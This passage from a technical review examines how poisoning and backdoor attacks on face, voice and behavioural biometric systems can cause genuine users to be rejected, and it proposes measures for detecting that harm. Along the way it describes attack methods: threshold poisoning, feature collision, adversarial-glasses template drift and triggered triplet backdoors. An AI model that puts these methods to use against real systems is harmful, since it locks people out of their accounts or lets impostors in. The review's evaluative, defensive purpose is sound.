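False rejections matter more where the attack did less damage overall. The one-class SVM's ν parameter caps the share of training images that it may leave outside the boundary. In the vulnerable configuration, ν was 0.05. With ν at 0.20 and the same 30 images, the classifier could treat the planted image as an outlier, and the average error rose only from 3.6% to 6.4%. By the same arithmetic, false rejections rose from about 17 to about 22, out of at most 60 genuine images. These are estimates from rounded set sizes, and the results varied a good deal between runs. But they fit Garofalo's interpretation that weak attack points tend to make the system unusable for its owner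 instead of letting strangers in.

More training data helped as well. With 90 images and ν at 0.20, the average error went from 1.6% to 2.0%.

Garofalo also turned the computed embedding into a picture. The method makes small random changes to one square of a photograph at a time and keeps those that bring the network's output closer to that embedding. In one test, the resulting image raised the error to 21%, compared with 23% for the embedding itself. Getting the picture into the training set is harder, and Garofalo concedes that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker could do so.

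### Flipped labels in a voice system

Jamdar and Belman (2025), in *SyntheticPop*, poisoned an SVM that protects voice logins against recordings and synthetic speech. The SVM is a reconstruction of VoicePop, a system that checks for the small bursts of breath a live speaker produces on sounds like "p". A genuine user whose voice it classifies as fake would be rejected, even though it does not check who is speaking.

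The positive class in this study is "fake", so a false positive is a real voice that the system rejects, and a false negative is a fake that it accepts. The abstract reports an accuracy of 69% under normal conditions, 37% after label flipping and 14% after the SyntheticPop attack, which adds an artificial low-frequency pop to some of the fake training recordings. But the 69% comes from a classifier trained on the full dataset of about 25,000 recordings, while the attacks used a balanced subset of 2,580 real and 2,580 fake recordings. Jamdar and Belman say the fair comparison is the clean classifier trained on such a subset.

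| Training data | Real voices rejected | Fakes accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, clean | 25.5% | 31.3% | 69.3% |
| Balanced subset, clean | 79.1% | 60.6% | 37.5% |
| Balanced subset, 20% of labels flipped | 78.7% | 61.0% | 37.2% |
| Balanced subset, SyntheticPop | 0% | 95.9% | 14.0% |

Label flipping made almost no difference compared with the matching baseline, and rejection of real voices even fell by half a percentage point. Jamdar and Belman judge the effect small and say that the attack's success rate can be discounted. The smaller training set, not the poison, caused accuracy to fall from 69% to 37%. In their survey, Kamel and colleagues repeat the drop from 69% to 14% but omit the matching baseline, from which accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points.

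SyntheticPop eliminated false rejection, because the poisoned system accepted every real voice. It also accepted nearly every fake, which made it useless as a defence.

The experiment is weak evidence that label flipping is harmless to users. The clean baseline already rejected four out of five real voices and performed worse than chance, which left little room for flipped labels to do further damage. Jamdar and Belman also adjusted the decision threshold slightly between the runs.

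Random label flipping is a poor way to lock out genuine users. In the nearest-mean example, with 100 samples in each class, flipping 20 labels on each side lowers the "genuine" average to 1.6 and raises the "impostor" average to 0.4, so the boundary stays at 1. Relabeling 20 genuine samples as impostors, with the impostor labels left unchanged, moves the boundary to 1.17 and raises the FRR to 4.8%. As Cinà and colleagues explain, random flips can be far less effective than the best choice of flips, but finding that choice is computationally intractable, so attackers rely on approximations.

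### Poison from other people's accounts

In the nearest-mean example, an attacker has to put samples that look like the victim into the impostor class. If that class comes from other users' accounts, the attacker can open an account and enroll with pictures of the victim.

The attacker doesn't necessarily need a false label. Kamel and colleagues describe a technique called feature collision, which looks for a sample x that minimises

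‖g(x) − g(v)‖² + λ‖x − b‖²,

where g is the network that produces the embedding, v is a sample from the victim and b is an ordinary sample from the attacker. The first term pulls the embedding towards the victim's, while the second keeps the sample looking or sounding like the attacker, and λ sets the balance between them. A human reviewer would see the attacker's face under the attacker's name and find nothing wrong. In a related test, Garofalo altered a photograph of one person until the classifier gave a probability of 94% that it showed somebody else.

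No published experiment appears to have poisoned a shared impostor pool to lock a user out, so this attack remains theoretical. Some indirect support comes from *Continuous Authentication Using One-class Classifiers and their Fusion* (2017), a study of phones that recognise their owners by movement and touch. It reports that researchers have conventionally used other users' samples as impostors, and cites earlier work in which the choice of impostors heavily affected performance. It also cites advice to train on genuine samples only, which would prevent this attack.

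The main objection is that other accounts' samples dilute the malicious ones. If a service has 1,000 accounts and trains each classifier on samples from 100 of them chosen at random, a single malicious account has a 10% chance of being in the victim's training data. Even then, it supplies only 1% of the impostor samples, which is too little to move an average far. An SVM is more exposed, because one sample in the right place can become a support vector. A company with 50 employees, where everyone's data goes into everyone else's classifier, is more exposed still.

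The same thing could happen by accident. If a person enrols twice, perhaps under a maiden name and a married name, the system trains each account's classifier to reject the other account's samples as an impostor's.

### Poisoning the threshold

An attacker can also raise the threshold without changing the scores, by adding high-scoring attempts to the impostor data that the operator uses to set it. The number of attempts needed depends on the operator's target FAR. In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, for example, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2023) tested speaker verification at a threshold calibrated to a false alarm rate of 1%. In effect, this puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of the impostor scores, so that only the top 1% would pass.

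If an attacker supplies 2% of those scores and places them all at or above the median genuine score, the 99th percentile will also be at or above that median, and at least half of all genuine attempts will fail.

With the bell curves from the nearest-mean example and the feature itself as the score, the 99th percentile of clean impostor scores puts the threshold at 1.16 and the FRR at 4.7%. If an attacker plants 20 of the 1,000 impostor scores at 2, the threshold rises to 2 and the FRR to 50%. Planting them at 2.5 raises the FRR to 84%. With only 5 planted scores, the tenth-highest score still comes from a real impostor, so the threshold is about 1.29 and the FRR 7.7%. The effect grows abruptly once the planted share exceeds 1%, because the attacker can then put the threshold almost anywhere.

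An attacker needs to plant fewer scores when the security target is stricter. An operator who wants an FAR of 0.1% and has 10,000 impostor scores sets the threshold using the top ten, so eleven planted scores are enough to raise it.

This argument also appears to be untested in biometric experiments. The closest work is on conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels and uses calibration data to choose a threshold so that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) shows how an adversary who alters the calibration data can shift that threshold so that the method leaves the true label out of the set more often, and derives a conservative threshold to limit the damage. The results don't transfer directly because the calibration scores there belong to true labels, whereas the biometric threshold above comes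 from impostor scores.

Defences that use percentiles have the same weakness. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) proposes filtering out poisoned samples with an outlier detector whose threshold is a percentile of the outlier scores of its training data. According to the paper, this works only if someone has vetted that data, because an attacker could otherwise poison the detector too.

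An operator who checks only impostor scores would not notice a poisoned threshold, because the FAR measured on the contaminated data is close to the 1% target. Testing a small set of trusted genuine attempts would reveal the attack, since at least half of them would fail.

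## Do attacks aimed at impersonation also harm the genuine user?

An attacker who wants lasting access to an account has a reason to keep its owner's logins working. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that users can re-enrol on their own and will probably do so once rejections become a nuisance. Re-enrolling replaces the poisoned template and ends the attack. A frustrated user might also complain to an administrator or switch to a password. A higher false acceptance rate (FAR) is less suspicious because it only shows when other people try to log in.

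Some attackers have less reason to keep the genuine user's logins working. Someone who needs a single login to empty a bank account loses little if the system rejects the owner afterwards. Someone who plants a backdoor in a network that many organisations use has to preserve its average accuracy, but not its accuracy for any particular user. Re-enrolling wouldn't remove such a backdoor, because the same network would process the new samples.

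Three studies of impersonation attacks also measured what happened to genuine users, with quite different results.

### A backdoor in a face template

Lovisotto and colleagues designed their attack to avoid disrupting the victim's logins. Their attacker has one photograph of the victim and knows which neural network the system uses, but has never seen the stored template. The attacker wears glasses with a coloured pattern that changes the network's embedding of their face. A program computes a series of patterns, from one that hardly moves the embedding to one that brings it close to the victim's.

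The attacker starts by wearing glasses with a pattern strong enough to pass the victim's threshold. The system accepts the image and adds it to the template, which extends the accepted region slightly towards the attacker's own face. The next pattern can therefore be weaker, and after enough updates the attacker can log in without the glasses.

Lovisotto and colleagues tested three face networks and three classifiers: one that compares a new image with the centroid, one that compares it with the nearest stored sample, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). They drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from 400 people and set the thresholds on 100 others, for whom the equal error rates were 0.9% to 3.0%. They added the glasses to the images digitally. Each victim started with ten enrolled images, and the system added every image it accepted and deleted none. An attack counted as successful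 once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's images without glasses.

The table shows the share of attacks that had succeeded after 1, 3 and 10 injections. These counts include the roughly one in five attempts that the system rejected.

| Classifier | Network | All samples weighted equally | Recent samples weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | FaceNet | 1%, 9%, 77% | 6%, 55%, 95% |
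| Centroid | VGG16 | 4%, 19%, 85% | 12%, 66%, 100% |
| Centroid | ResNet-50 | 2%, 20%, 97% | 10%, 86%, 99% |
| Nearest sample | FaceNet | 40%, 93%, 95% | 86%, 97%, 97% |
| Nearest sample | VGG16 | 61%, 98%, 100% | 92%, 100%, 100% |
| Nearest sample | ResNet-50 | 38%, 95%, 96% | 98%, 99%, 99% |
| One-class SVM | FaceNet | 6%, 35%, 81% | 10%, 49%, 73% |
| One-class SVM | VGG16 | 9%, 42%, 94% | 12%, 50%, 71% |
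| One-class SVM | ResNet-50 | 9%, 54%, 87% | 13%, 63%, 80% |

Meanwhile, the victims' false rejection rate (FRR), measured on images from outside the enrolment set, barely changed. The paper shows this in a chart without giving the numbers, and only for equally weighted samples.

### Why the owner could still log in

In the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, which quickly made the system reject the victim, the template held only five images and dropped old ones. That attack also aimed to replace the victim's template with the attacker's, whereas the later attack stopped as soon as the system accepted the attacker about half the time.

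A worked example shows how one template can match two people. The face network in *FaceNet* (2015) scales every embedding to length 1. In 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so two strangers' embeddings are about √2, or 1.41, apart. For this network and the centroid classifier, Lovisotto and colleagues list a threshold of 0.959. If that number is a distance, as their description of the classifier suggests, the system accepts the attacker once the centroid has moved 0.46 towards the attacker's face. It still accepts the owner's typical image until the centroid has moved 0.96. Between those two points, it accepts both people.

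Suppose the attacker always submits the most extreme sample that the system will accept. With ten enrolled images and no deletion, the attacker gains access after 7 injections and the owner loses it after 19. If the system stores just the latest five images, the attacker gains access after 3 injections and the owner loses it after 4. Variation among real images of one person narrows the gap in both cases, but the example fits the measured results fairly well. Against this classifier, three injections rarely gave the attacker access, ten usually did, and neither shut out the owner.

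With the nearest-sample classifier, added images can't raise the owner's FRR as long as her own images stay in the template and the threshold doesn't change. But this classifier is easy to attack, because a single poisoned image close to the attacker's face can be enough to let the attacker in.

Lovisotto and colleagues found that the false acceptance rate rose slightly for the one-class SVM. They count the one-image attack by Garofalo and colleagues among those that block the victim, although it mostly caused false acceptances.

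### After the attacker gets in

The FRR chart does not cover templates that give recent samples more weight, which probably leave the owner worse off. Lovisotto and colleagues weighted each sample by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with x running from −5 for the oldest to 5 for the newest. If ten enrolled images followed by ten poisoned ones are spread evenly over that range, the owner's images are all still stored but carry only 13% of the weight in the average, compared with 50% under equal weighting.

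Using the backdoor can do further damage, because a self-updating system adds the attacker's face to the template each time the attacker logs in with it. In the FaceNet example, the system rejects the owner's typical image once the attacker's face makes up more than about 68% of a template that weights all samples equally. The template would never reach that point if the owner logged in as often as the attacker, but it might if the owner rarely used the account. Lovisotto and colleagues leave the long-term effects for future work.

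An attacker who doesn't know the network can still disrupt the genuine user's access through failed attempts. When Lovisotto and colleagues computed the glasses on one network and used them against another, only about 15% of attacks succeeded, mostly because the system never accepted the altered images. They note that Face ID switches to a PIN after five failed attempts. An attacker with access to the device could therefore keep disabling the owner's face login without changing her template. The FRR would not show this, because it counts only rejected samples.

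### Typing and touch behaviour

The template attack does not change the neural network, but a backdoor planted during training can affect everyone who uses the network, including people the attacker is not targeting.

Many of these networks learn from triplet loss. Each training example consists of three samples: an anchor a from one person, a positive p from the same person and a negative n from somebody else. In the version that *FaceNet* uses, the loss for one triplet is

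max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α),

where f is the network and α is a margin. The loss is zero when the negative is further from the anchor than the positive is, by at least α in squared distance. Otherwise, training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away. With α = 0.2 and squared distances of 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, the loss is 0.1, and it vanishes when the negative reaches 0.7.

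*Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues, 2026) poisoned such triplets in a system that recognises phone users by their behaviour. The data came from 51 people doing four tasks: typing, reading text, browsing a gallery and tapping. The study trained two kinds of encoder on sequences of 50 time steps: a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the steps in order and carries information forward, and a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN), which detects short patterns anywhere in the sequence.

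To plant the backdoor, they copied negatives, added a trigger by setting four features to a constant high value in the last five time steps, and relabelled the copies as positives for the target user. Training then pulled other people's behaviour towards the target's when it contained the trigger. This was meant to make the system accept an impostor who reproduced the trigger as the target.

According to the abstract, performance on clean data is largely preserved. The FRRs in the table are one minus the true acceptance rates given in the paper.

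| Task | Encoder | FRR, clean → poisoned | FAR, clean → poisoned | Triggered samples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | LSTM | 16% → 24% | 16% → 24% | 29% |
| Typing | 1D-CNN | 19% → 28% | 18% → 27% | 35% |
| Reading | LSTM | 18% → 23% | 18% → 23% | 31% |
| Reading | 1D-CNN | 21% → 27% | 20% → 26% | 36% |
| Gallery | LSTM | 22% → 26% | 26% → 32% | 25% |
| Gallery | 1D-CNN | 30% → 35% | 29% → 36% | 30% |
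| Tapping | LSTM | 34% → 37% | 33% → 40% | 41% |
| Tapping | 1D-CNN | 38% → 43% | 33% → 40% | 48% |

False rejections rose in all eight comparisons, by between 3 and 9 percentage points. On the typing task, the system rejected genuine users about 50% more often than before. Lahrech and colleagues acknowledge in their results section that the attack increases false rejections, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

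The researchers don't say how they set the acceptance threshold. On the typing and reading tasks, the FRR and the FAR are within one point of each other before and after poisoning, so they probably reset the threshold to the equal error rate each time. That would be reasonable for a newly trained network, but it understates the harm in a system with a fixed security target. To bring the LSTM's typing FAR back down from 24% to 16%, an operator would have to raise the threshold. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the FRR would then be about 34%, roughly double the original rate.

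The poisoned networks separated genuine samples from impostor samples less well, so a moved threshold can't explain all of the damage. Lahrech and colleagues also report that the area under the ROC curve fell by 5 to 7 percentage points in every comparison. This area is the probability that a random genuine sample scores higher than a random impostor sample, and it does not depend on any threshold.

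One possible reason is that the trigger occupies only the last tenth of each sequence. The rest of a poisoned positive is another person's ordinary behaviour, and a network that doesn't learn to rely on the trigger alone will learn to treat the two people's normal behaviour as similar. The last column of the table fits this explanation. The poisoned systems accepted triggered samples at most 10 points more often than ordinary impostor samples, and on the gallery task they accepted triggered samples less often. Much of the attack's effect was therefore a general loss of accuracy, and a more effective backdoor might harm genuine users less.

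The size of the harm is uncertain. Lahrech and colleagues describe the poisoned share of the data as small but give no number, and they report no repeated training runs. With 51 users, a three-point change could come from randomness in training, although eight increases out of eight would be surprising if poisoning had no effect. They also don't report the target user's FRR separately from everyone else's.

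The claim that the backdoor is stealthy is based on a comparison with two evasion attacks, FGSM and PGD, which alter samples at login. On the LSTM typing task, true acceptance was 76% with the backdoor, 66% under FGSM and 60% under PGD. But an evasion attack harms genuine users only while it continues, whereas a poisoned network will keep rejecting them more often until somebody replaces it.

### Backdoors in complete face recognition systems

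Deployed face recognition systems usually use several networks. A detector finds the face, an antispoofing network checks that it belongs to a live person, and an extractor computes the embedding. A genuine user can be rejected at any of these stages. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor in just one of these networks could compromise the whole system, using 20 combinations of networks and 15 attack scenarios.

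In Le Roux and colleagues' main scenario, an insider enrols while wearing a trigger, such as a small patch or a patterned mask, and anyone who wears the same trigger can then log in as the insider. The insider takes part willingly, so nobody is impersonated against their will, and any false rejections would affect the system's other users. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to create "master face" backdoors, whose trigger would match people who had enrolled normally, but these mostly failed.

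They do report false rejections on clean images for the extractors tested on their own. The test used IJB-B, a standard face benchmark, with each threshold set to produce a fixed FAR. Because the FAR is fixed, any loss of accuracy has to appear in the FRR, which makes this a better comparison than the one in the behavioural study. The table leaves out two backdoored extractors whose training failed.

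| Extractor | FRR at 0.1% FAR: clean | Backdoored | FRR at 0.01% FAR: clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 16.7% | 13.7–14.7% | 30.7% | 25.0–26.3% |
| IRSE50 | 4.7% | 4.2–4.6% | 8.2% | 6.9–7.3% |
| MobileFaceNet | 7.3% | 7.3–8.5% | 15.3% | 14.4–20.1% |
| ResNet50 | 5.8% | 5.1–5.5% | 10.6% | 8.9–11.0% |
| RobFaceNet | 11.7% | 9.6–11.9% | 24.2% | 17.5–25.8% |

(The RobFaceNet range at 0.1% treats one printed value of 98.1% as a misprint for 9.81%. The same extractor has an FRR of 18.1% at the stricter setting, and an FRR can't fall when the threshold rises.)

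Most backdoored extractors rejected genuine users slightly less often than the clean ones, but poisoning is unlikely to be the cause. Le Roux and colleagues made the backdoored versions by training the clean ones for another 70 epochs, or passes through the data, and did not give a clean extractor the same extra training. The additional epochs may have improved accuracy by more than the poison reduced it.

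MobileFaceNet is an exception to the paper's conclusion that backdoors don't affect performance on clean faces. At the stricter setting, 11 of its 12 backdoored versions rejected a larger share of genuine comparisons than the clean version did. The worst rejected 20.1%, compared with 15.3% for the clean version.

The two failed extractors did far more harm. At an FAR of 0.1%, the FRR rose from 4.7% to 25.6% for one version of IRSE50 and from 16.7% to 99.1% for one version of GhostFaceNetV2. When Le Roux and colleagues put the GhostFaceNetV2 version into a complete system, it matched nearly everyone with everyone else. Keeping the threshold used in that test would let in strangers as well as genuine users, and resetting it to an FAR of 0.1% would lock out almost everyone. A buyer would probably notice either failure before deployment, so an attacker has good reason to discard such a network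 and try again.

The results for complete systems don't clearly show how often those systems reject genuine users. The relevant columns are labeled as false rejection rates on clean images but seem to contain acceptance rates. For example, they list 96% for an antispoofing network without a backdoor, which, if it were a rejection rate, would mean that the network rejected nearly every live face. Tested alone, the backdoored antispoofing networks had equal error rates of 2.0% to 5.5%, compared with 2.8% and 4.5% for the two clean ones.

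An attacker may be able to reduce any side effects by poisoning less data. Le Roux and colleagues usually put the trigger on 5% or 30% of the images, depending on the method. In one extractor, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time when they poisoned only 0.05% of the images, but they don't report the false rejection rate on clean images at that level.

Extractors like these are open-set, meaning they must handle people who were not in the training data. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier research mostly concerned closed-set classifiers, which recognise only a fixed list of people. Such studies often report a single average accuracy for clean images. For example, *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports an average clean accuracy of 98.34%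 for backdoored classifiers on a dataset of 1,595 people. If everyone has the same number of test images, locking one person out completely would lower that average by only 0.06 percentage points.

### When impersonation is likely to cause false rejections

The genuine user is fairly safe from false rejection when the poisoned samples go into her own template, the system keeps her old samples at full weight, and the attacker stops once they can log in. The accepted region then grows or shifts a little but still covers her face. Her risk rises if the system deletes her old samples or gives them less weight, if the attacker keeps logging in while she doesn't, or if her embeddings and the attacker's are too far apart for any single centroid to be close enough to both.

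In a shared network, the attacker has less control over who is affected. Collateral harm probably depends on how easily the network can learn the trigger separately from normal human variation. The face extractors, which learned from thousands of identities, mostly made this separation. The behavioural encoders, with 51 users and 32-dimensional embeddings, lost accuracy for everyone. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that size caused the difference.

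An attacker's wish to stay hidden protects genuine users least in systems that already reject them often. A face login that starts rejecting its owner a quarter of the time will soon attract attention. But someone whose typing the system already rejects in 16 out of 100 attempts may not notice a rise to 24, so the attacker has little reason to prevent it.

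## What do overall error rates hide, and what should be measured?

An error rate averaged over a whole system can hide false rejections in two ways. If poisoning harms only a few people, the average barely changes. If it lowers everyone's scores together, researchers who choose a new threshold before measuring won't see the harm, but a system already in use would keep its old threshold and reject people more often.

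### A few victims among many users

Suppose a system falsely rejects each of its 1,000 users 2% of the time, and poisoning raises the false rejection rate (FRR) of three of them to 60%. The average becomes (997 × 2% + 3 × 60%) / 1,000, or 2.17%. An operator who watches only the average would probably attribute the rise to chance, even though the system now rejects three users on most of their login attempts.

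Errors can be this concentrated without any attack. Eberz (2018), in *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication*, calculated each user's FRR in 16 datasets of walking, mouse movements, eye movements and touchscreen swipes. One eye-movement dataset covered 30 people and had an average equal error rate (EER) of 6.9%, but the system never rejected 93% of them. The other two people accounted for all the false rejections, and the average implies that the system rejected them nearly every time. The touchscreen dataset had a lower EER of 3.0%, but the system falsely rejected 95% of its 41 users at least once.

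Readers can seldom tell which pattern a result reflects. Eberz surveyed 25 systems for continuous authentication, which keep checking the user during a session, and found that most papers reported only averages. Two published a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the system accepts each person's samples under each person's account. *FETA* (2022), a study of touch-based authentication, reports that researchers in that field still mostly publish average EERs and that their test methods differ widely.

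Speech researchers had noticed the pattern much earlier. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) called speakers whom a system has trouble recognising "goats" and tested whether they exist. From an evaluation with more than 500 speakers, they selected women recorded on one type of microphone, so that differences between handsets would not be mistaken for differences between people. Among the 39 women with at least five test recordings, scores differed from speaker to speaker by more than chance would explain. At a threshold where the system wrongly rejected 1% of genuine attempts, the most goat-like quarter of the speakers accounted for 75% of those rejections.

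The 75% is much less certain than the finding that speakers differ. The narrowed data contained 535 genuine attempts, and 1% of those is about five misses. Doddington and colleagues also seem to have ranked the speakers by the same scores from which they counted the misses, which would concentrate the misses at the top of the ranking even if all speakers were alike. They doubt that goats are a separate class and think speakers more likely vary along a continuum. They also found no apparent correlation between how hard a woman was to recognise and how easy she was to imitate, so a user's false acceptance rate (FAR) may be a poor predictor of her FRR.

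Some users always have a high false rejection rate (FRR), so a high FRR alone is not evidence of poisoning. A test has to compare each user's FRR with the same user's FRR on a clean system.

### The same equal error rate, but more rejections

Suppose genuine scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.70, impostor scores follow one with a mean of 0.30, and both have a standard deviation of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.50, the FRR and the FAR are both 2.3%. Poisoning then lowers every score by 0.10. The two curves are as far apart as before, so the error rates are now equal at a threshold of 0.40, and the EER is still 2.3%. But the deployed system still uses 0.50, so its FRR rises to 15.9% and its FAR falls to about 0.1%.

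The nearest-mean classifier described earlier behaves this way if the score is the distance from the boundary, because the planted samples lower every score by the same amount. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, wouldn't show the shift either. The true acceptance rates that Lahrech and colleagues reported for their behavioural backdoor also wouldn't show it, if they did reset the threshold each time.

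Even without poisoning, an EER is a poor guide to how often a system will reject its users at the threshold an operator needs. Sugrim, Liu and colleagues, in *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems* (2019), give the example of a developer who must keep the FAR at 10%. The developer's current system, which recognises touchscreen swipes, has an EER of 19.8%. Switching to an alternative with an EER of 18.5% would raise the FRR at the required FAR from 20% to 40%.

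Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. Sugrim and colleagues took a classifier that separated people badly and tested it on 2,000 samples, half of them from authorised users. Its best accuracy was about 60%. When only 10% of the samples came from authorised users, its best accuracy rose to about 90%, because the threshold that produced it rejected nearly everybody. Such unbalanced data is common because researchers often recruit a group of people, treat one of them as the user and count the others as impostors. Sugrim and colleagues found it in 23 of the 35 papers they surveyed.

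Zhao and colleagues found that their face system's 3% FAR, measured on other people's ordinary samples, did not predict how often it would accept random inputs. Similarly, an FRR measured on a clean system does not predict how often the system will reject genuine users after someone poisons it. Averages also hid differences between users. One voice system accepted 1% of random inputs on average but nearly all of them for one user. In a simulation with 50 users, Zhao and colleagues made one person's samples increasingly variable. That person's account ended up accepting almost any input, while the averages over all users stayed the same.

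### Measures that would show the harm

The table shows several measures for the two worked examples, assuming that all users start out alike, scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10, and there are enough attempts to know every rate exactly.

| Measure | Three of 1,000 users attacked | Everyone's scores lowered by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average FRR at the deployed threshold | 2.0% → 2.2% | 2.3% → 15.9% |
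| EER | 2.0% → 2.1% | 2.3% → 2.3% |
| Highest FRR of any user | 2.0% → 60% | 2.3% → 15.9% |
| Average FRR in the worst decile of users | 2.0% → 3.7% | 2.3% → 15.9% |
| Share of users with an FRR above 10% | 0% → 0.3% | 0% → 100% |
| Gini coefficient of the users' FRRs | 0 → 0.08 | 0 → 0 |
| Largest fall in a user's average margin | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Each user's false rejection rate (FRR) at the deployed threshold is the most direct measure, but it takes many attempts to estimate. The international standard for biometric tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), has an annex on test size, and DIN, the German standards body, lists two rules of thumb among its contents. Under the rule of 3, if n independent attempts produce no errors, a tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. Thirty logins without a rejection thus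 rule out only an FRR above 10%. Under the rule of 30, a tester needs to see 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. That takes about 1,500 attempts by the same person at an FRR of 2% but about 50 at 60%, so a severe lockout is much easier to confirm than a mild one.

A login can also fail before any score is computed, because the system doesn't capture a usable sample. ISO/IEC's standard has separate clauses for these capture failures, for errors in comparing samples and for the rejection of a whole login attempt. If the camera fails to find a face in 1% of attempts and the matcher rejects 2% of the rest, the user fails in 1% + 99% × 2% = 2.98% of attempts. A poisoned face detector could increase capture failures without changing any scores, so a tester should count them too.

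**Change in the genuine margin.** The margin can reveal harm before the system rejects anyone, as in the first few updates of the face attack by Biggio and colleagues. But an average margin can miss poisoning that makes scores more variable. If a user's average margin stays at 0.20 while the standard deviation of her scores doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, her FRR rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. Reporting a low percentile of her margins as well as the average would solve this. Retraining can also change the scale of the scores, which makes margins hard to compare between the old and new models.

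The worst decile and the share of users whose FRR exceeds a limit both reduce a long list of FRRs to one number. The worst decile is easy to understand but dilutes a small group of victims, since three people make up only 3% of a decile of 100. In a real system, people whom it always recognised badly may already fill the worst decile. If they all have FRRs above 30%, a victim whose FRR rises from 2% to 20% won't appear there.

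Testers can count victims directly by measuring the share of users above a stated FRR, but a limit of 10% misses a user whose FRR rises from 2% to 9%. The count can also include users who are not victims. If 1,000 users with a true FRR of 2% make 50 attempts each, about three will have an observed FRR of 10% or more by chance, as many as the attacker harmed in the worked example. Testers therefore need the same count from a clean system, and they should set the limit before they see the results.

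**The Gini coefficient.** Economists use this coefficient to describe how unequally a country's income is distributed, and Eberz applied it to errors. For n users with FRRs r₁ to rₙ and an average of r̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n²r̄).

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every user has the same false rejection rate (FRR) and approaches 1 when one user out of many has all the errors. Eberz preferred it to several alternatives. The highest error rate tends to grow with the number of people tested, and the standard deviation does not distinguish a few extreme users from many moderately bad ones. Kurtosis does respond to extremes, but it would have to be combined with the standard deviation, and there is no obvious way to rank systems by two numbers. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*, the 2017 conference paper behind this part of the thesis, proposes the coefficient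 as an addition to the usual error rates.

The Gini coefficient is a weak detector of poisoning. The attack on three users raises it from 0 to 0.08, whereas the false rejection rates in Eberz's 16 datasets had coefficients between 0.55 and 0.93 without any poisoning. It does not rise when poisoning harms all users equally, and it can fall if poisoning adds the same number of rejections to every user.

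The coefficient also needs a lot of data per person. If every user has a true FRR of 2% and makes only ten attempts, most will have no rejections and a few will have one or two. The expected coefficient is then about 0.83, even though the users are identical.

Eberz recommends the coefficient partly because it does not depend on the average error rate. That holds for incomes, which have no such upper limit, but an FRR can't exceed 100%, so the coefficient can't exceed 1 minus the average FRR. One of the walking datasets has an average error rate of 28.4% and a listed coefficient of 0.87, above the maximum of about 0.72. The other walking dataset has the same listed coefficient, so the 0.87 is probably a copying error.

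A high coefficient can be good for an operator but bad for a victim. Eberz suggests that concentrated false rejections may be desirable, because the operator can investigate the few affected users or let them log in another way. But if an attacker caused the concentration, moving the victim to a password may be what the attacker wanted.

Sugrim and colleagues also criticise the Gini coefficient, but they use the name for a different quantity, twice the area under the ROC curve minus 1. It measures how well scores separate genuine users from impostors, not how errors are distributed among users. In the example where every score falls by 0.10, it stays at about 0.995.

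**Score histograms.** Sugrim and colleagues recommend publishing the ROC curve with histograms of authorised and unauthorised users' scores on the same axis. They advise against scaling the two histograms to the same area, because the raw counts show how unbalanced the data are. A chart like this, with the deployed threshold marked, would clearly show a drop of 0.10 in all scores. But it pools all users, so if everyone makes the same number of attempts, three victims out of 1,000 would contribute only 0.3% of the genuine scores and hardly be visible. Plotting a separate histogram for each victim, before and after poisoning, would avoid this problem.

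**Poisoned samples until rejection.** For attacks on self-updating templates, a tester can also count how many poisoned updates it takes before the victim's FRR passes a stated level, such as 50%. This measures how much effort a lockout takes. Counting updates until the first rejection would be much less reliable, because a user with an ordinary FRR of 2% has a 64% chance of at least one rejection in 50 attempts. Some victims may never reach the stated level during the test, and leaving them out would make the attack look faster than it is, so it is better to report the share of victims still below the level after each update. The count also depends on how often the victim logs in between poisoned updates, so the tester has to state that frequency. A measurement in days would also depend on the attacker's pace, which is harder to know.

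**Differences between groups.** If poisoning damages a shared network, the harm may fall mainly on people who resemble the target or who were rare in the training data. Suppose the FRR rises from 2% to 10% for a group of 50 people out of 1,000. The overall FRR rises only to 2.4%, but the group's FRR is now five times that of everyone else. The draft testing standard that ISO/IEC circulated in 2019 lists population demographics among the factors that influence performance and has a section on reporting results across such factors. Comparing groups can't replace results for individuals, though, because it would miss three victims scattered over three large groups.

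### Comparing a clean system with a poisoned one

A test of poisoning needs two versions of the same system that differ only in the poison. Both should have the same users, clean samples and random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. The clean version should also get as much extra training as the poisoned one, which the clean face extractors of Le Roux and colleagues did not. Adding an equal number of harmless samples to the clean version would separate the effect of poison from the effect of more data.

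One pair of models is not enough, because training the same network with a different seed can change some users' FRRs. Training several clean models shows how large these changes are. The tester should also choose the victims in advance, so that whoever fared worst isn't labelled the victim afterwards, and report them separately from bystanders.

The tester should set the threshold on clean data and then measure the poisoned system twice. The first measurement keeps that threshold and shows what users would experience until somebody recalibrates the system. The second resets the threshold to restore the original false acceptance rate on trusted impostor samples, which shows whether recalibration would help.

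| Effect of poisoning | FRR, frozen threshold | FAR, frozen threshold | FRR, threshold reset to 2.3% FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
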